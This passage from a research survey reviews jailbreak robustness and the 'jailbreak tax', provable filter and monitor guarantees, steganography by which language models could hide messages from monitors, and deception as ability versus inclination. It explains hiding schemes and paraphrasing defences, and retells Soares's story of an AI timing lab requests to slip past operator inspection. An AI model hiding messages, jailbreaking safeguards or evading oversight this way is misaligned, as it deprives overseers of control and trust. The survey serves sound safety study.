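A company could go further and have the model check its own answers with its full ability. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter would still use the untrusted model. This objection is stronger for a model from a hostile supplier than for a company's own model, which may be mostly well behaved and only need its answers checked. Their conclusion that judgement has to be part of an intelligent system supports this approach. The theorem also doesn't apply to filters that read the model's internal activity, because they use the results of the model's computation.

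Checking is still not guaranteed to work. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that inputs designed to fool a filter might succeed even when the filter is as powerful as the model it checks. When the same model writes and checks an answer, one misleading story may fool it both times.

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that read a model's answers. For any model M, there exist a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from M's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model it checks. This standard of harm depends on solving a hard puzzle. If harm is easy to recognise, a filter is trivial to build, as both Ball and colleagues and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) observe. The theorem is therefore more relevant to advice with hidden consequences than to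 plain instructions for making a weapon. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client.

### Guarantees that are possible

Some recent theorems show that a safeguard works. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) describes a system with a judge that correctly labels every answer, a fallback answer known to be safe, and trusted software that replaces each harmful answer with the fallback. No prompt can then produce a harmful answer, and harmless answers stay the same. The proof is easy because it assumes the hardest part, a judge that makes no mistakes. Without the judge, fallback and trusted software, it is easy to confirm that a particular prompt produces a harmful answer by running it, but computationally hard to certify that no prompt does.

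For agents, software can often enforce a rule exactly by watching actions instead of predicting them. No method can always tell from a program's text whether it will ever make a payment above $1,000, but a monitor can stop the program when it tries. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor prevents every forbidden action and never stops a program that follows the rules, provided it can observe and block every action and has an exact list of what to forbid. This works for payments but not for scam emails, because sending an email is an ordinary action and the harm is in the text.

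Guarantees are also easier for a system with a narrow purpose, such as a customer support chatbot, than for a general assistant, which has no fixed subject because its users may ask about anything. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a certificate that caps the probability of an answer outside the system's subject, even when an attacker chooses the prompt. In the paper's tests, the caps were tight and led to few additional refusals.

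Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid the need to recognise harm at all. Their method combines *k* models, of which at least *s* are safe, without knowing which ones:

1. Choose a model at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate how likely each of the *k* models was to write that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all *k*.
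4. If the answer is rejected, try again, up to *R* times in total. If none is accepted, give no answer.

The chance of an unsafe answer is then at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models. Suppose one of three models is malicious and gives a particular harmful answer 30% of the time, while the other two would each give it one time in a billion. Each time that answer comes up, the method accepts it with a probability of about one in 100 million. With 100 tries, the chance that the user receives it is at most one in ten million.

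However, the method often gives no answer. This happens with probability (1 − *Z*)^*R*, where *Z* measures how much the models' likely answers overlap and *R* is the number of tries. With 100 tries, a *Z* of 0.05 leaves 0.6% of requests unanswered, but a *Z* of 0.0001 leaves 99% unanswered. Even harmless language models' answers may overlap very little, since there are many ways to word a long answer. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against a backdoor in one model than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models at once. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by identifying unsafe models and excluding them.

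### Worst cases and real attackers

In the 1980s Fred Cohen proved that virus detection is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always decide whether a program is a virus. The proof doesn't establish how often a good detector makes mistakes. Antivirus software is still useful because it catches many known viruses and forces attackers to keep writing new ones.

Amer and colleagues show that undecidability alone doesn't force a filter to make frequent mistakes. For any pattern of ordinary use, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted texts as rarely as anyone likes. It permits a finite list of the most common acceptable texts and blocks everything else. This is not a practical design, because the list could be impossibly long and someone would have to check it.

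Attackers, however, don't send typical requests. Glukhov and colleagues also use malware as an example, but to make the opposite point: detection remains difficult in practice because the people who write malware actively try to avoid it. Amer and colleagues express the problem as a lower limit on the expected loss per use:

loss ≥ (share of uses by attackers) × (chance that an attacker succeeds) × (damage from a success).

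If one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, 1% of attackers succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $1 per use. This holds even if the filter almost never makes a mistake with ordinary users.

None of the theorems gives the second number in this formula, because an attack can exist without anyone being able to find it with reasonable effort. Wolf and colleagues come closest, since their formula gives a prompt length, and text from a badly behaved model worked as prompts in their experiment. For most attacks, only tests with a stated budget can show how likely an attacker is to succeed. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a rule about the meaning or effect of a model's output specify a tolerable error rate, the expected use and the kind of attacker, rather than require that the model never break the rule.

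## Whether more capable models are easier or harder to attack

An attack's measured success rate applies only to the model tested, and developers replace their models every few months. If a weakness follows from an ability, it should get worse as the ability improves. Some evidence fits this prediction. For example, larger models learn faster from harmful examples in a prompt. But recognising an attack is also an ability. A more capable model may notice that an instruction in an email didn't come from the user, or that a story disguises a real request. If this skill improves faster than the ability the attack exploits, more capable models will be harder to attack.

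Studies that seem to disagree about whether more capable models are easier to attack often measure different things. Some measure how often an attack works, others how much effort it takes to find, and others how useful the answers are, since a model can comply and still get everything wrong. One of these can change without the others. For example, an attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once, so even if that takes a whole day, the effort per answer may be very small.

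### How much ability survives a jailbreak

Few people can judge whether a model's instructions for building a bomb would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions whose answers could be checked. They told or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then jailbroke them and checked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded math problems to be about things like bombs, which triggered the model's own safety training. They kept a problem only if the model could solve it when it was reworded to be about unicorns, so that strange wording alone couldn't explain a wrong answer.

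They define the jailbreak tax as

tax = (*a* − *j*) / *a*,

where *a* is the original model's accuracy and *j* is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it didn't refuse. Across eight kinds of attack, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The worst losses came from a method in which another AI model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target answers. The tax had no clear connection with how often an attack worked. In one test, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded on fewer than 20% of biology questions, but the answers it did get were about as accurate as usual. Larger Llama models, with up to 405 billion weights, paid about as much tax as small ones.

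Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found a different pattern in newer models. The average tax fell from 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of their 28 jailbreaks came from experienced testers, and 19 used ciphers, including one that turns letters into chess moves. They tried each jailbreak on five sets of biology questions with ten styles of prompting and kept the best score. Opus 4.6 with a jailbreak scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without one on every set of questions. Only Opus 4.6 ran at maximum thinking effort, which explains part of the difference, but the tax also tended to fall from model to model without that setting.

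Stronger models lose less performance under jailbreaks, mainly because they are better at decoding. A model that receives a question in cipher must decode it before answering. Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode the question, while Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku couldn't. Jailbreaks based on role play or planted instructions need no decoding, and most of the performance loss they cause had already disappeared in Claude Sonnet 4.

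Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that require reasoning than on questions that require recall. The average loss was 21.8% on a test of graduate-level science, where reasoning step by step raises accuracy by 25 percentage points, and 12.0% on a test of biological knowledge, where it adds only one point. Zhu and colleagues suggest that coping with the jailbreak uses up capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small mistakes then spread to later steps. If a jailbreak spoiled 2% of steps, a one-step answer would be unaffected 98% of the time and a ten-step answer only 82%. They did not test this explanation, and the pattern comes from only five sets of questions. But in a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% of its performance, which is consistent with the explanation.

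Differences between the attacks may explain much of the contrast with the Llama results. A misleading story that another AI model writes around a question may distract even a model that reads well, but a cipher stops being an obstacle once the model can read it. Zhu and colleagues also searched for the best way to prompt each jailbroken model, as a determined attacker would. Running both sets of attacks on the same models would show which difference matters most.

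A lower tax does not mean that stronger models are easier to jailbreak. Most of the 28 jailbreaks fail against Anthropic's current classifiers. If an attack works on a share *s* of *n* questions, the attacker gets about

*n* · *s* · *a* · (1 − *t*)

correct answers, where *t* is the tax. Suppose the attacker has 100 questions. A weak model with an accuracy of 60%, a tax of 33.1% and a success rate of 90% gives 36 correct answers. A strong model with an accuracy of 90% and a tax of 7.7% gives 75 at the same success rate, but only 17 if better safeguards cut that rate to 20%.

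Safeguards can't depend on that, however. In February 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It finds a string that gets past the classifier when placed before a question. The question stays the same, so the model can ignore the string and answer normally. Zhu and colleagues found that 92% to 100% of exchanges got past the classifiers on three Claude models, with a tax on accuracy below 5%. Strings that evaded the classifier more thoroughly did not reduce accuracy further. The test used only 25 harmful requests, and the evasion rate counts every exchange the classifier let through, possibly including some the model refused.

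### More time to think

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers can let them do this for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks that neither model had been trained against. In one series of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker could write almost anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42 or give seven times the correct answer. With enough reasoning, the success rate of many-shot attacks fell towards zero. Instructions planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings.

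In some of these tests, a little more thinking initially made the attack more successful. The attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, which meant solving the problem and then multiplying, and the model couldn't do that with very little thinking. Both predictions can therefore be right about the same model, with ability helping the attacker at first and the defender later.

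Human attackers had a harder time too, though the effect was smaller. Forty testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview at the lowest thinking level, roughly 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest.

More thinking did not stop every attack:

- Some requests were ambiguous. An attacking model could remove the signs of bad intent, for example by turning a question about hiding plans for self-harm into a request to compare online privacy tools. Answering the new request may break no rule, so there is nothing for extra thinking to catch.
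- Attackers with access to the weights could directly optimise the numbers that represent tokens inside the model. With enough of these artificial tokens, the attack still worked at the thinking levels tested.
- A "think less" prompt made the model cut its reasoning short. It worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and a developer can watch for unusually short reasoning.

Ambiguity is the most serious of these for ordinary chatbots. It is the same problem as with requests to repair code.

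Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also protects smaller open models, but makes them less robust if the attacker can see the reasoning. That is a problem for downloadable models, whose users can read everything the model writes. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that thinking time helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that model size doesn't explain the pattern. It recommends training on attacked data first, because extra thinking then helps more.

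### Larger models and training on attacks

Size alone does not reliably protect a model from attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights, most of which they had trained to classify text. On film reviews, an optimised string of characters fooled the smallest model almost every time and a model with about 12 billion weights less than 20% of the time. But on spam, one model was easier to fool than a model one-fiftieth its size, and when the models had to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

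Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach the same robustness. They also resisted attacks better when the attacker moved the adversarial string from the end of the text to slightly earlier. No model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning, so even the larger models' robustness generalized only partly.

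Howe and colleagues also compared the two sides' costs. Let *D* be the computing power spent on adversarial training and *A* the computing power an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. For a model of a given size, the results roughly follow

*A* = *k* · *D*^*r*,

with *r* below 1. If *r* were 0.5, a developer who quadrupled *D* would only double the attacker's costs. This favours the attacker, but *k* was higher for larger models. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually cost more than defending it. The forecast depends on extending a trend from classifiers that are tiny by current standards.

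OpenAI's recent models show how much training can achieve at a much larger scale. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. Resistance to instructions planted in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), making successful attacks about 18 times rarer. The company credits new training methods. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in training, so Astra did more than memorise known attacks. However, OpenAI built those tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier models, which exaggerates the improvement. Astra is also more capable as well as better trained to resist attacks, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

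### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method, but the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and the answers they produce are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

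The extra hours needed for an attack seem to come from developers' work on safeguards. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that getting past safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds a similar gap within a single model, which general ability can't explain. In data from a public competition, the models' scores on a science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack (*R*² = 0.097). UK AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its safeguards don't keep up, for example when it understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't.

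Results from 2026 give less precise times. Penligent, a security vendor, cites OpenAI's documentation in reporting that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks and did not appear to reduce the model's performance, unlike those in Zhu and colleagues' agent test. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

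An ordinary attacker would probably need longer than these times. In an earlier collaboration, OpenAI gave the institute's testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections so the testers could test the others separately. An outsider would have none of this help and might lose an account while searching for a jailbreak. But once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, other attackers can use it without having to find their own.

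### The gap between attacker and target

The attacker's ability matters as well as the target's. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had AI models attack each other in more than 600 pairings. They first trained the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. The attackers used persuasion, role play and similar human tactics, making up to 25 attempts per request. More capable models were better attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets.

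Panfilov and colleagues measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. For an attacker with score *x* and a target with score *y*, they define the gap as

*δ* = log(*x* / (1 − *x*)) − log(*y* / (1 − *y*)).

The success rate *S* then follows an S-shaped curve, which for a typical target is log(*S* / (1 − *S*)) = 1.73*δ* − 0.79. The table shows the formula's predictions.

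| Attacker's score | Target scoring 80% | Target scoring 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 9% | under 1% |
| 80% | 31% | 3% |
| 89.8% | 64% | 11% |
| 95% | 87% | 31% |

On this account, a model's robustness depends on how capable its attacker is. The target in the middle column stays the same, but its chance of withstanding an attack falls from 91% to 13% as attackers improve. A company's model can therefore become less secure when someone else releases a stronger model that attackers can download. By the same logic, a human attacker, whom Panfilov and colleagues assume would score 89.8%, will succeed less often against each new generation of models. A low success rate in human testing may reflect the testers' limits and give little assurance about attackers with better AI.

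The lower rows of the table are extrapolations, since the strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. The formula also covers only attacks in which the attacker tries to outwit the target. It doesn't cover attacks that require no great intelligence, such as adding random typing errors or running an automated search for strings that fool a classifier.

The institute's competition data seem to contradict the finding that more capable models are harder targets. One likely reason is that Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same safety instructions, which removed some of the differences between developers. The attackers in the competition were also people, who may have been more capable than most of the models.

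Safety training can outweigh the capability gap between attacker and target. Four of the 29 targets, all early Llama models, resisted much stronger attackers than the formula predicts they could, while later Llama models followed the general trend. One of the four, Llama 3 8B, was apparently trained on attacks. The other three were Llama 2 models, a family known for refusing harmless requests, so some of their resistance probably came from a tendency to refuse that also made them less useful.

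## Hidden messages in ordinary text

Filters and human reviewers judge a model by the text it writes, which works badly if the text also carries a message that only its intended recipient can find. Hiding a message in text that looks ordinary is called steganography. Unlike encryption, which conceals only the contents of a message, steganography conceals that the message exists. A model that could do this might pass information to another model, or to a later copy of itself, without its readers noticing. The theory of steganography predates language models and is fairly precise about what hiding a message requires.

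### The prisoners' problem

In *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, Simmons (1984) imagined two prisoners planning an escape. A warden reads all their letters and will put both in solitary confinement at the first sign of a code, so they have to plan in letters that look innocent.

Simmons had found a way to hide messages in a system that seemed to leave no room for them. Suppose the warden lets the prisoners add check digits to each letter so that the recipient can tell whether someone forged it. Simmons's later paper *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* explains that if the check digits contain *r* bits, the prisoners can use *k* of them for a hidden message and leave the other *r* − *k* to protect against forgery. With 20 bits, a forger has about one chance in a million of guessing correctly. If the prisoners use 8 of those bits for a hidden message, the forger's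 chance rises to one in 4,096. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden message can be as hard for the warden as breaking the cipher behind the check digits.

In 1998 Christian Cachin turned the warden's job into a statistical test. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, compares two probabilities for every possible text *x*: the probability P(*x*) that someone with nothing to hide would send it, and the probability Q(*x*) that someone hiding a message would. The difference between the two is

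*D* = the sum over all *x* of P(*x*) · log₂(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)).

If *D* is zero, the hiding is perfectly secure, and the warden can do no better than guess. If *D* is small but positive, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner has at least a 2^(−*D*) chance of missing a hidden message. Over *n* independent letters, this minimum falls to 2^(−*nD*). With a *D* of 0.01, it is 99.3% for a single letter but only about 0.1% for 1,000 letters.

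How well a message is hidden depends on what kind of text is ordinary for the people exchanging it. Well-encrypted text looks like random digits, so it would be perfectly hidden among prisoners who normally sent each other random digits, though Cachin points out that no warden would allow them to do that.

### Fifty choices between synonyms

Suppose a writer can use either "begin" or "start" in a sentence, and ordinary writers use each half of the time. If the writer and a friend agree that "begin" means 0 and "start" means 1, the choice carries one bit. A text with fifty such choices carries fifty bits, enough to spell any ten-letter word.

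A patient warden might still notice a pattern, because every letter starts with a 0 in the usual eight-bit code for text, so every eighth choice would be the same. Encryption removes this pattern. The two friends share a key made of fifty coin tosses, and the writer reverses each bit of the message where the key has a 1. The resulting bits are as random as the coin tosses, so each synonym appears half of the time whatever the message is. The text's statistics do not change and *D* is zero. Even a warden who knows the method and every pair of synonyms learns nothing without the key.

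*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) applies the same principle to whole texts. The sender produces an ordinary text, lists all the texts that were equally likely, and sends the one whose number in the list matches the secret. For long texts, the length of the hidden message can approach the text's entropy, which measures in bits how much free choice went into writing it.

Most synonyms are not equally common. If people write "big" 75% of the time and "large" 25%, but a sender uses each half the time, *D* is 0.19 per choice. After fifty choices, the guaranteed minimum share of messages that the warden misses falls to about 0.14%.

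### Hiding without changing the statistics

Nobody can write down the probability of every letter a prisoner might send. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) proved that a sender can hide messages without knowing these probabilities. Their proof replaces Cachin's perfect security with a weaker requirement, that no warden with realistic computing power can tell letters with hidden messages from ordinary ones.

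One simple method for hiding a message uses a secret key to label every possible text 0 or 1 in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. To send a 1, the writer drafts an ordinary letter and sends it if its label is 1. Otherwise, the writer drafts a second letter and sends that one, whatever its label. Because the labels have nothing to do with what the letters say, choosing by label doesn't favour any kind of content. The letter sent has the right label three times out of four, so the writer repeats the bit in further letters and the recipient takes a majority vote. With 25 letters per bit, the vote gives the wrong bit about once in 300 times.

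The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption, though nobody has proved it. Hopper and colleagues also showed that secure hiding is impossible if one-way functions don't exist or if the sender cannot produce convincing ordinary text.

Hiding *k* bits in one text by sampling drafts alone takes about 2^*k* drafts, which is roughly a thousand for ten bits and a million for twenty. Hopper and colleagues proved that a method that works for every kind of text can't do much better if it can only draw samples.

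A language model can do better because it calculates the probability of each next token. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, used these probabilities to achieve Cachin's perfect security for any source of text whose probabilities are known. In the example of "big" and "large", the rule could be:

- If the next encrypted bit is 0, write "big".
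- If it is 1, toss a coin and write "big" or "large".

"Big" now appears 75% of the time, the same share as in ordinary text. A recipient who sees "large" knows that the bit was 1, but if the word is "big", there is a two-thirds chance that the bit was 0. Each choice conveys only 0.31 bits on average, so a fifty-bit message needs at least 160 choices.

A rule like this is a coupling, which pairs encrypted bits with texts so that both keep their original frequencies. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, and that the couplings with the lowest total entropy carry the most information. Finding the best one exactly is computationally hard, but fast approximations come within one bit of it. In tests with GPT-2, an early language model, the difference from ordinary output was no larger than rounding error.

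The method can be slow, and *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes it as hard to use with a full-sized vocabulary. The guarantee also holds only if the text arrives unaltered and the sender knows the exact probabilities of ordinary text. Nobody knows these probabilities for a person's letters, but ordinary text for a chatbot is whatever it normally writes, which its own probabilities define exactly.

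### An ability that fluent models share

Hiding a message takes some freedom of wording, a good sense of what ordinary text looks like, and a key or convention that the recipient shares. Most prose, unlike a multiplication table, can be worded in many ways. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured the entropy of a small Llama model's answers. It averaged 521 bits for mathematics questions and 783 bits for general requests, or a little over 600 bits per thousand characters.

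Fluent models already have most of the skills needed to hide messages in ordinary text. A model that can paraphrase can produce several equally natural wordings, and one that can follow a code can choose between them by a rule. People rely on both skills when they ask for an acrostic poem or a text in a company's house style. Developers use a form of steganography when they watermark a model's output by slightly changing the probabilities of certain words so that software can later recognise the text.

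Removing the ability would damage these uses, so the weakness looks capability-entailed. Training a model to refuse requests for hidden messages would stop people who ask openly but leave both skills in place. Banning one code would not help much either, because a sender can switch from synonyms to punctuation or the order of a list. *StegoBench* tried to teach models 18 hiding schemes through further training and found that this worked when a scheme relied on local word choices.

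The argument applies better to simple codes than to secure ones. Encrypting a message without writing anything down takes arithmetic that paraphrasing doesn't require, so a model could write very well and still be bad at hiding messages. This limitation offers less protection with agents, which can often run encryption software. Measurements of frontier models in 2025 and 2026, including *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, *NEST* (2026) and *Despite Instructions* (2026), found that the ability was mostly limited to simple schemes at first but was improving.

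A model that can hide messages will not necessarily do so. It also needs an incentive to hide a message and a recipient that can decode it, and training can supply both by accident. Roger and Greenblatt cite CycleGAN, an image model that learned to convert one kind of picture into another and back again. Its training rewarded accurate reconstruction of the original. Hiding details of the original in the converted picture improved the score, so the two halves of the system learned a shared code that nobody had asked for. Mathew, Matthews and colleagues report in *Hidden in Plain Text* that hidden codes between language models can also arise indirectly from pressure to score well.

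This part of the weakness is more like a fixable flaw, because it depends on what the training rewards. Roger and Greenblatt expect the risk to arise when training rewards correct answers but penalises some of the reasoning that leads to them, since a model can then earn more reward by putting that reasoning in a form the penalty doesn't cover. A developer who stops penalising the reasoning loses some control over how it reads, but removes much of the incentive for a code and leaves the model just as good at paraphrasing.

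### What rewording removes

Wardens can also alter the letters. Postal censors in the Second World War sometimes deleted harmless-looking sentences at random in case they carried a hidden message. One twentieth-century censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the recipient wired back to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

Rewording blocks hidden messages because it replaces the writer's word choices with someone else's. If a second model rewrites the text and makes each of the fifty synonym choices itself, the recipient gets fifty bits of noise. The first model can still encode a message, but the recipient can no longer read it.

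*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) gives an upper limit on the hidden information that can survive an ideal paraphraser, which keeps a text's meaning but chooses the wording afresh. The paper treats writing as choosing which facts to convey and then choosing words for them. After ideal paraphrasing, the text can carry no more hidden bits than the entropy of the choice of facts.

Hopper and colleagues had found a similar limit for any warden who must keep changes within agreed bounds. Let *δ* be the largest share of ordinary texts that the warden could replace with the same text without breaking those bounds. No method that works for every kind of text can reliably get more than log₂(1/*δ*) bits through per text. If the warden may replace one text in a thousand with the same bland letter, the limit is about ten bits. If the letters are so specific that only one in a million could be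 replaced this way, the limit is about twenty. A warden who could replace every letter with a fresh one would block all hidden messages, but would also block all ordinary ones.

In practice, rewording can remove much of the hidden information. Roger and Greenblatt hid messages in answers with several schemes, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the answers and keep only what was relevant to the question. One scheme made the model begin by stating an age between 0 and 63, which carries six bits. A paraphraser that drops irrelevant remarks deletes it. Once suspicious-looking text was excluded, rewording almost always left fewer than 3 bits per thousand characters. At that rate, the fifty-bit message would need about 17,000 characters.

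Using GPT-3.5 to rewrite GPT-4's answers added about 5% to the price and up to 50% to the waiting time. Mathematics answers barely changed in quality, but general answers did 8% worse in comparisons. Rewording also works poorly for poetry and other text where the exact words matter.

The 3-bit figure applies to fairly simple schemes from 2023. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 hide one of eight colours in each sentence. Rewording reduced the capacity from about 39 bits per thousand characters to about 14, which is still nearly five times Roger and Greenblatt's figure.

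### What meaning still lets through

A writer can hide a message in the meaning of a text, which a paraphraser has to preserve. Someone explaining gravity might choose between 16 equally good examples, and that choice can encode four bits. If they choose a falling apple, a faithful paraphrase will still be about an apple. The order of steps in a computer program can carry information in the same way, and a paraphraser that doesn't understand the program can't tell which steps are safe to swap. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising unusual choices, for instance by expecting the best-known example of a phenomenon, which limits the writer's choices before the text is paraphrased.

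*Conceptual Steganography* (2026) compared codes that hide messages in ideas with codes that hide them in keywords. In one idea code, the signal was whether a step of reasoning anticipated a failure. After the text was paraphrased, the idea code delivered more messages intact than the matching keyword code for every model and set of questions tested, in one case by 35.8 percentage points.

Heavier paraphrasing can remove more of a hidden message, but it starts to damage the content. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) tested two paraphrasers on summaries of people's finances. Codes based on meaning survived ordinary paraphrasing almost untouched. Heavier paraphrasing made codes based on structure and grammar much harder to read, but also blurred facts such as high expenses and negative cash flow. A model that used the summaries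 to accept or reject applicants then leaned towards accepting them, even when the summaries had contained no hidden message.

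## Deception as an ability and as an inclination

A model can deceive its readers by hiding a message from them, but also by reporting that a program passed its tests when it failed, or by leaving out a fact that would have changed a user's mind. A developer who wants to prevent this could try to remove the model's ability to deceive, or only its propensity (its inclination to deceive).

Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that a model deceives someone in situation *x*. The highest value of *q*(*x*) over all situations, including those in which a user asks for a lie, reflects the model's ability to deceive. Its inclination to deceive is the average of *q*(*x*) over the situations that come up in ordinary use. For example, a model might bluff almost every time when playing poker but almost never lie about its own work.

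Researchers also need a definition of deception that they can apply to a model without knowing its internal states. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts an output as deceptive if it communicates the opposite of information available to the model from its training or prompt, and if a trusting reader who acted on it would help the model carry out its instructions. Taken literally, this definition excludes cases where people or models mislead others by choosing which truths to tell.

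### Why the ability comes with other abilities

To deceive a listener, a speaker has to understand that the listener can hold false beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) therefore links deception closely to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe.

A tutor and a liar both need to predict what someone with given beliefs will believe after reading a text. The tutor uses that prediction to choose the text that brings the reader's beliefs as close as possible to the truth, while the liar uses it to bring them close to some falsehood. So a model that can predict what a confused student will conclude from an explanation has most of what it needs to mislead that student.

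Other useful jobs need the same skill. An agent negotiating the sale of a house has to judge what the buyer will infer from each offer and avoid revealing the owner's lowest price. A model that checks invoices for fraud has to recognise what a false invoice is meant to make a clerk believe, and a model playing a con man needs the skill too. A route planner doesn't need it, but a general assistant does. The ability to deceive is therefore probably capability-entailed, at least in its simple forms. Keeping up a lie for months also takes other abilities, such as remembering what each person has heard and hiding revealing thoughts from monitors. Tutoring requires neither of these, so developers may be able to limit long deceptions without harming the tutor.

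Early tests fit this view. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) found that GPT-4 could understand and induce false beliefs in others, while earlier models could not. Reasoning step by step improved GPT-4's performance in complicated scenarios. It was unclear why GPT-4 did better than earlier models, since it differed from them in size, data and training methods.

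These tests measured ability. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the prompts described what each character knew and gave the model an aim it could achieve only by deceiving someone. A model that solves such a puzzle has shown that it can reason about beliefs, but not that it would pursue a deceptive aim of its own. Hagendorff also found that prompts encouraging a Machiavellian attitude changed how readily models deceived. The weights were the same with and without those prompts, so a model's inclination to deceive can change while its ability stays the same.

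### Reaching deception by an unblocked route

Even if a model has to keep the ability to deceive, training might remove the inclination. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argues that this is much harder than it looks and uses a story to illustrate why.

An AI designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. The human operators inspect unusually long instructions before running them, and sometimes throw them out. The developers have trained the AI against deception so thoroughly that any thought about avoiding this inspection shuts down immediately. But the AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays, and it has a general habit of investigating obstacles. When its thoughts about the delays keep stalling, it tries another general habit and restates the problem in abstract form, as a network of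 points joined by weighted links. Some of the points represent operators, and the weights represent how carefully they check. The AI searches the network and finds that it can avoid the delays by sending a dozen or so small requests first and the long one on a particular weekday. This plan gets round the inspection, but none of the thoughts that led to it were of the kind the AI had been trained to shut down.

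Every habit in the story is one that a capable AI needs. Training an AI to avoid thoughts about fooling people would do little harm to its abilities, but training it never to look at a problem from another angle would severely damage them. On Soares's account, the AI deceives because deception really would serve its aims, and a good general reasoner is good at finding and using such facts about the world. If this is right, the inclination to deceive is also capability-entailed for any AI whose aims deception would serve. An AI might seem easy to make honest while it is weak, then stop being honest once it can reason more abstractly.

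The argument generalises an older idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's. According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a developer who sees that an AI prefers some bad plan *X* may add a penalty meant to rule it out. The AI's next choice may then be *X*′, the plan most similar to *X* that escapes the penalty. For example, a company might reward a sales assistant for each sale and penalise false statements about the product. The assistant may switch to true statements that give a false impression. If the company penalises those as well, the assistant may stop mentioning the product's faults. Each penalty stops one technique, but the assistant is still rewarded for sales it makes using the others.

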